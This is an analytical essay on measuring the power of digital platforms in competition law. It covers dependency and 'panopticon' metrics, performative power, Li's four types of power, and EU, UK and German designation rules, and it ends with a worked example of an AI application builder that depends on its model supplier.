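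In Foucault's account of the panopticon, inmates have to know that someone may be watching. An online marketplace gains an advantage over its sellers even if they do not know what it records. The advantage may be greater in that case, because the sellers take no precautions. Haggerty complains that the panopticon dominates the study of surveillance so much that scholars neglect features that do not fit it, and this complaint applies here to some extent. Prisoners cannot leave, whereas the commission's report says that firms may share information through a hub voluntarily, because they trust it or find it convenient.

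The report concludes that panopticon power does not as such arise from one firm's dependence on another. This is hard to reconcile with Lianos's later view that a central position gives power only if it creates dependence, unless the dependence can come afterwards. A marketplace could use its sellers' data to launch competing products, and the sellers might then need its favourable placement to survive. But a seller who could leave at any time may also lose sales to a copy, and so be harmed by the marketplace's use of its data without ever depending on the marketplace. That seems a good reason to keep panopticon power as a separate category.

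### The proposed measure of panopticon power

The commission's report sets out a metric based on an earlier working paper by Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski, so the published version may differ. It starts from three properties that make data valuable: volume (the number of observations), quality (such as accuracy, relevance and timeliness) and scope (how easily the data combine with other data and how many subjects they cover). The metric leaves out scope because its value varies too much from case to case, although the report says it can be very important in mergers.

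The report's example has an online retailer and a physical shop that buy from the same three vendors and compete for the same consumers. Each sale gives a retailer some information, and the authority scores the quality of that information from 0 to 1. A retailer's share of the valuable data is:

Data share = βV × (share of all recorded sales) + βQ × (share of all quality points)

The weights βV and βQ add up to 1 and reflect how much volume and quality matter for the use in question. The report calls an HHI calculated from these data shares the PANOPTICON-HHI.

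The report gives no figures for the two retailers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the online retailer records 600 sales with a quality score of 0.8 each, and the shop records 400 with a score of 0.3 each. The online retailer has 60 per cent of the sales and 480 of the 600 quality points, or 80 per cent. If the two shares are weighted equally, its data share is 70 per cent and the shop's is 30 per cent. The index is then 5,800 on the usual scale of 10,000, compared with 5,200 for sales alone.

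The result depends heavily on judgement. The online retailer's share is 62 per cent if volume gets nine tenths of the weight and 78 per cent if quality does. An authority could obtain sales counts fairly easily, but to score quality it would have to inspect each firm's data, rate several properties and decide how much each one matters to a retailer. The report does not say what value of the index should cause concern.

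The formula also rewards volume twice, because it measures quality by adding up the scores of a firm's records. A firm with 100 perfect records gets 100 quality points, while a firm with 900 poor records scoring 0.2 each gets 180. The firm with the poor records therefore leads on quality as well as volume. Averaging the scores would avoid this.

A more basic problem is that the metric counts only a firm's own transactions. The report defines panopticon power as the ability to learn about a whole network, including firms that the hub has no direct or indirect relations with. Citing the legal scholar Lina Khan, it also mentions that Amazon tracks what shoppers search for and cannot find, what they leave in their baskets and what their mouse hovers over. None of these events is a sale, so they could affect the result only through the quality score. The metric is close to a market share calculated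 in data instead of money, and an authority would still have to decide which firms compete to collect the data.

It also leaves out what firms can do with their data. Lianos and colleagues observe that data become valuable when a firm has the computing and analytical skills to exploit them. Two retailers with identical records would score the same even if only one employed anyone who could analyse those records.

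Nobody seems to have tested the metric on real data. The Greek authority's report illustrates it only with the two imaginary retailers, and the test that Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski describe in their abstract concerns dependency. Greece's 2022 note to the OECD defines panopticon power in one sentence and then discusses the supermarkets. A useful test would check whether marketplaces with higher data shares are better at choosing which of their sellers' products to copy.

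### Seeing users and steering them

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a different measure for digital firms in *Performative Power* (2022). They ask how much a platform can change what its users do. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause by choosing among a given set of actions:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

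Here N is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the platform took action f. The distance between z(u) and z_f(u) measures the change. Suppose a search engine could move a shop from first to second place in its results. If it did, 120 out of 1,000 users would no longer click on the shop, and the rest would behave as before. If each lost click counts as a change of 1, the average change is 0.12. If no other available action had a greater effect, 0.12 would be the search engine's performative power over those clicks.

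A firm can have either this power or panopticon power without the other. A payment company may know what millions of people buy but be unable to influence their choices. The publisher of a printed shopping guide may strongly influence its readers while knowing almost nothing about them. Large platforms often have both powers, and can use what they observe about their users to decide how to influence them.

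Performative power is closer to agenda-setting power, because it could measure a search engine's influence over shoppers who never reach the fifth page of results. It also doesn't require a price or a market definition.

Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt have since measured it in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024). They used a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for volunteers, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. They found that lower placement substantially reduced clicks on a result, and related this to the Google Shopping case. They did not need Google's cooperation because the extension made the changes on the users' own computers. An outsider could not measure panopticon power in the same way, since the relevant records are inside the firm.

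The result still depends on which actions the researcher considers realistic. A search engine that could hide a shop completely would have more performative power than one that could only move it down a place. The measure also counts helpful and harmful influence alike. A search engine that replaced a fraudulent shop with an honest one might change as many clicks as one that promoted its own service.

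## From a measurement to a finding about a technology or AI firm

Competition law treats power and harm as separate questions. A dominant firm breaks the law only if it abuses its position, for example by selling below cost to drive out a rival. Even a perfect measure of dependence or panopticon power would therefore settle only part of a case.

How much a measurement would settle depends on the legal rule. Dominance concerns a firm's position in a whole market, while abuse of economic dependence, which some national laws prohibit, concerns a firm's power over a particular trading partner. Under a third kind of rule, an authority designates powerful firms in advance, and they must then meet certain duties. No authority or court appears to have relied on either of the article's metrics to reach a finding under any of these rules. The closest case is the Greek supermarket inquiry, which was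 run by Lianos's own agency and ended without intervention.

An authority could also use the metrics less ambitiously, to decide where to investigate. The Hellenic Competition Commission's research report describes software that screens for cartels this way. A Korean system introduced in 2006 automatically checks bids submitted to 332 public procurement agencies. A suspicious pattern does not prove that firms colluded, but officials can use it to decide where to look. They could use the dependency metric the same way for supply chains, since the Greek authority calculated it for 11 product categories from data it already held. This seems the best use of the metric for now, because a false alarm would waste some officials' time, which is much less serious than wrongly finding a firm dominant.

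### Dominance

To prove abuse of dominance in the EU, an authority must define a market, show that the firm's economic strength lets it prevent effective competition there, and show that it abused that strength. US courts instead look for monopoly power, which they define as "the power to control prices or exclude competition" (quoted in Li).

Neither definition requires a particular kind of evidence, so an authority could submit a dependency figure. European courts already accept dependence as a sign of dominance. In 2003 an EU court upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant as a buyer of travel agents' services in the UK, although it accounted for only about 40 per cent of the air tickets they sold. One reason was that the agents could not do without its tickets. The OECD secretariat includes this idea, the "unavoidable trading partner", in its survey of concepts for digital markets.

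If one hotel gets 60 per cent of its bookings from a platform, that proves little about the platform's position in the whole market. An authority would need similar figures for a representative sample of hotels, and evidence that they had no other way to get those bookings. The metric would then support the usual study of alternatives without replacing it.

Authorities can also act against something close to panopticon power without using an index. In 2020 the European Commission objected to Amazon's use of other sellers' non-public data to adjust its own retail offers. Li notes that the case ended in 2022, when Amazon promised to stop. The Commission's objections concerned what data Amazon collected and how it used them. A court would probably want that evidence even if it had an index, because a firm with 70 per cent of the valuable data may not be using them against anyone.

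The definition of the market still matters a great deal in American cases. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the Federal Trade Commission, which had sought to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge held that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and that the commission had not shown that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. The article's dependency metric would have helped little, because the version tested in Greece measures the monetary value of trade between firms, and people use these services for free.

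### Abuse of economic dependence

Of the metrics, the dependency metric is closest to the law. Under German law, a firm has relative market power over another if the other firm has no sufficient and reasonable alternatives and there is a clear imbalance between their power. This test is very close to Emerson's theory. French law requires an authority to show that one firm depended on another, that the stronger firm abused this dependence, and that the abuse was liable to affect competition.

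Lianos and colleagues call power of this kind the "black spot" of contract law and competition law, because a firm can have it without having power over a whole market. The European Commission dealt with economic dependence in several cases in the 1970s and 1980s but no longer does so. Lianos and colleagues attribute the change to a fear that the concept permits overly broad and politically influenced intervention. In *Exploitative Abuse and Abuse of Economic Dependence*, Bougette, Budzinski and Marty attribute the general reluctance mainly to a lack of reliable economic criteria, and argue that modern statistical methods can now measure dependence well. Their argument supports the aim of Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski's article, but it also means that there are alternatives to the article's formula.

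The formula does not suit these laws well, because an authority has to examine two named firms and the Greek calculation did not account for who traded with whom. Casciaro and Piskorski's measure of power imbalance would be more useful.

In practice, authorities have relied on contracts and market facts. In 2020 the French authority found that Apple's premium resellers depended on Apple, partly because their contracts made it hard to move to competing brands. Lianos and colleagues cite a 2022 French decision on Google and news publishers as another use of the concept of dependence. But the authority closed that case by accepting Google's commitments on how it would negotiate payment, so it never had to prove the publishers were dependent.

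### Designation in advance

Three laws let authorities regulate large digital firms without proving an abuse first.

| Designation | What the authority must show | Where the article's concepts could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper (EU) | A significant impact on the EU's internal market, an important gateway between businesses and customers, and an entrenched and durable position | Users' difficulty in leaving and advantages from data, if the firm falls below the numerical thresholds |
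| Strategic market status (UK) | Substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity | The number of businesses using the service and the firm's influence over how they operate |
| Paramount significance across markets (Germany) | A position that matters for competition well beyond one market | Control over other firms' access to customers and suppliers, and access to data |

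The EU's Digital Markets Act mostly relies on size thresholds instead of measuring power directly. It presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if its turnover or market value is high enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These numbers are easy to check, but they do not measure how much businesses depend on the service, since 10,000 businesses might use a service that they could all easily leave. A dependency measure would be most useful when a firm disputes the presumption or when the Commission wants to designate a firm below the thresholds.

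The UK and German laws leave more room for judgement than the EU's thresholds do. One of the UK criteria, influence over how other firms behave, closely resembles the article's architectural power. Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski's complaint that labels such as "gatekeeper" lack a theory therefore applies less to these two laws. Still, authorities have designated Google under all three laws without using the article's metrics.

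Designation also changes what the firm can argue later. Lianos and colleagues explain that an EU gatekeeper cannot defend a prohibited practice as justified in the particular case, apart from narrow exceptions such as security. The UK law allows an exemption if effective competition survives and the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition. So a mistaken designation would be harder to correct in the EU, which is a reason to be careful about basing one on an untested index.

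### Power as a capacity

Li credits Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski's "A Coat of Many Colours" with a stronger theoretical basis for power in ecosystems and thinks its two metrics may improve measurement. But Li objects that later applications have mostly measured power without explaining how it might cause harm, and that the article deals only with economic power.

This is part of a wider complaint that new theories of power overlap and leave gaps. Theories about data, gatekeepers and ecosystems often describe the same firm, because the owner of an ecosystem usually controls both the gateway and the data. But Li argues that none of them explains what happened to Renren, a Chinese social network similar to Facebook. WeChat began in 2011 as a messaging app, and Renren's annual report for that year did not list it as a competitor. In April 2012 WeChat added a feature for sharing text and pictures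 with friends. Renren's monthly users fell from 56 million to 45 million, and its owner eventually sold the network. Li accepts that other factors may have contributed.

Li proposes to define power as A's capacity to affect B's will or action according to A's own will. A capacity can exist without anyone using it, and prices and market shares are only evidence of it. Li distinguishes four types:

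- *Economic power* is the capacity to make others give more or gain less in a transaction.
- *Political power* serves a firm's political aims.
- *Informational power* covers both acquiring information and spreading it.
- *Technological power* is the capacity to change one's own products.

Li applies this to Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. The European Commission approved it after finding no sign that WhatsApp planned to become a social network. Li argues that the Commission should also have asked whether WhatsApp could have become one, what the change would have cost and how soon its owners might have changed their minds. The Commission also noted that 70 to 90 per cent of WhatsApp's users were already on Facebook, and concluded that combining the services would make little difference. Li thinks the same overlap could suggest that the merger would matter, because users who already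 had their friends on WhatsApp might easily have moved to a social network there.

The dependency metric would have missed this possibility, since two firms can threaten each other without trading with each other. So Li has found a gap in the article. But Li acknowledges that the theory of potential competition, which concerns firms that might enter a market, already existed in 2014. The Commission gave it one paragraph. A more thorough investigation might have corrected the mistake without a new concept of power.

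Li's types of power also have problems. Technological power does not fit Li's general definition because it acts on a firm's own product, which has no will. Some types overlap, as when Google's ranking of shops is informational, technological and economic at once. Political power is easy to exaggerate without a measure. When Facebook blocked news in Australia in 2021, it won concessions on a law on payments to news publishers, but parliament passed the amended law within days. Li wrongly writes that the block made the government drop the law.

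Li deliberately proposes no measures. An assessor could use the four types to decide what to look for, but would still need evidence for each one. Li gives a good example from the Google Android case. In 2016, Google handled 95 per cent of searches on Android devices that came with Google Search and the Chrome browser installed, but less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought Windows phones may already have preferred Microsoft's products, but the gap is so large that this preference is unlikely to explain all of it. This comparison is more persuasive evidence of the power of a default setting than a network score would be.

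### Contracts, informal rules and code

Lianos and colleagues trace a firm's power over its ecosystem to three levels of governance. Contracts set royalties, exclusivity and the conditions for ending a relationship. Informal governance works through reputation, perks and standards of behaviour. Technological governance works through algorithms, patents and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one firm's software use another's.

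The technological level can create dependence that doesn't show up in the contracts. Suppose a marketplace's software automatically moves a seller down the results when too many customers return its goods. The seller may not have agreed to this rule or even know about it, and there is no clause for a court to strike out. Lianos and colleagues use Shoshana Zuboff's word "uncontract" for such arrangements, in which an automated procedure replaces promises and negotiation.

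Lianos and colleagues place ecosystems on a scale from collaborative to captive. Six features determine the position: how hard it is to enter or leave, how transparent the rules are, how formal they are, whether members can adapt them, whether members give money or data in return, and how disputes are resolved. The scale covers features that the Greek calculation left out, such as how hard it is to leave. But they have not yet tested the scale on real platforms or given the features scores, so two assessors could easily place the same ecosystem at different points.

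The EU Court of Justice's Android Auto judgment (2025) makes technological control more important in law. The Court held that a dominant firm's refusal to make its platform work with another firm's app can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform. This rule applies when the dominant firm did not develop the platform solely for its own business. An authority must still prove dominance, but in such cases it no longer has to show that the other firm is completely dependent on the platform.

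### An application builder and its model supplier

The article's abstract covers free services, multi-sided platforms and ecosystems but does not mention AI. Lianos and colleagues mention AI only briefly, for instance when suggesting that better data analytics and AI computing may add to a central platform's advantage. Applying the article's measures to AI firms is therefore a later extension.

An imaginary company sells contract-review software to law firms. It has annual sales of €10 million and runs the software on AI models that other firms supply over the internet. Eighty per cent of these sales come from work done by one supplier's model. An authority would need several measurements to determine how far the company depends on this supplier.

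*Share of use* is the simplest measure, but the authority should weight it by sales, because a builder may send thousands of trivial requests to a cheap model and only a few to the one its customers are mainly paying for.

The authority needs to test the *alternatives*. It could run the same contracts through other models and ask customers whether they would accept the results. Suppose other models could do the work behind €6 million of the €8 million in sales that rely on the supplier.

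*Switching cost* includes rewriting instructions, checking the new results and losing sales in the meantime. Suppose the rewriting and checking take three months and cost €500,000. If the supplier cut the company off without warning, the company would lose €2 million of sales in those three months. Over the rest of the year it would lose another €1.5 million from work that no other model does well enough. Adding the €500,000 brings the first-year total to €4 million, or 40 per cent of annual sales, before subtracting the fees it would save. In each later year it would lose €2 million, or 20 per cent. So the company's dependence is 80 per cent if the authority looks at present use, 40 per cent in the first year and 20 per cent in the long run.

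Some evidence on alternatives comes from the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who have reported that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The news site The Record reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the companies find these models cheap, effective and easy to customise. Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the application builder that makes the coding tool Cursor.

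This suggests that many builders could leave an American supplier, though these three firms have more engineers than most. The chairs also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If that is right, switching costs are much higher than in the invented example, and a builder that changes models may only exchange one dependence for another. The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work, so builders with government customers would have fewer alternatives than others. A builder without its own computers may also come to depend more on a cloud provider to run an open-weight model.

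*The supplier's dependence on the company* is probably tiny. If the company pays €1 million a year to a supplier with revenue of €10 billion, the company's payments make up 0.01 per cent of that revenue. But the supplier may depend heavily on all its builders together, as with Google and news publishers.

*The supplier's dependence on cloud providers and chips* is harder to judge. An authority would need to know how much of the supplier's computing comes from each provider, how long its purchase commitments last, and how long it would take to adapt its software to another company's chips. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the AI developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. They warned that the deals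 could raise the cost of switching providers. They also warned that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, which is essentially a concern about panopticon power.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switched provider each year. Customers may stay because they are satisfied, but the CMA also found technical and commercial barriers to switching. A model supplier that has power over the builder may therefore be in a weak position with its own cloud provider. If the supplier raises its prices, it may only be passing on higher computing costs, in which case an authority that studied only the builder and the supplier would blame the wrong firm.

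One builder's long-run loss of 20 per cent would be far from enough to prove that the supplier is dominant, especially if open-weight models belong in the same market. Designation, by contrast, would depend mainly on what service the supplier offers and how many people use it. The Digital Markets Act covers search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no separate category for AI models. When the CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025, it included the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant.

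The builder would have its best chance under a law on economic dependence, and the case might depend on how much notice it received. With six months' notice, it could switch before losing access, which would cut its first-year loss from €4 million to €2.5 million. A supplier that cut it off overnight would be exploiting a dependence that longer notice would largely have removed.
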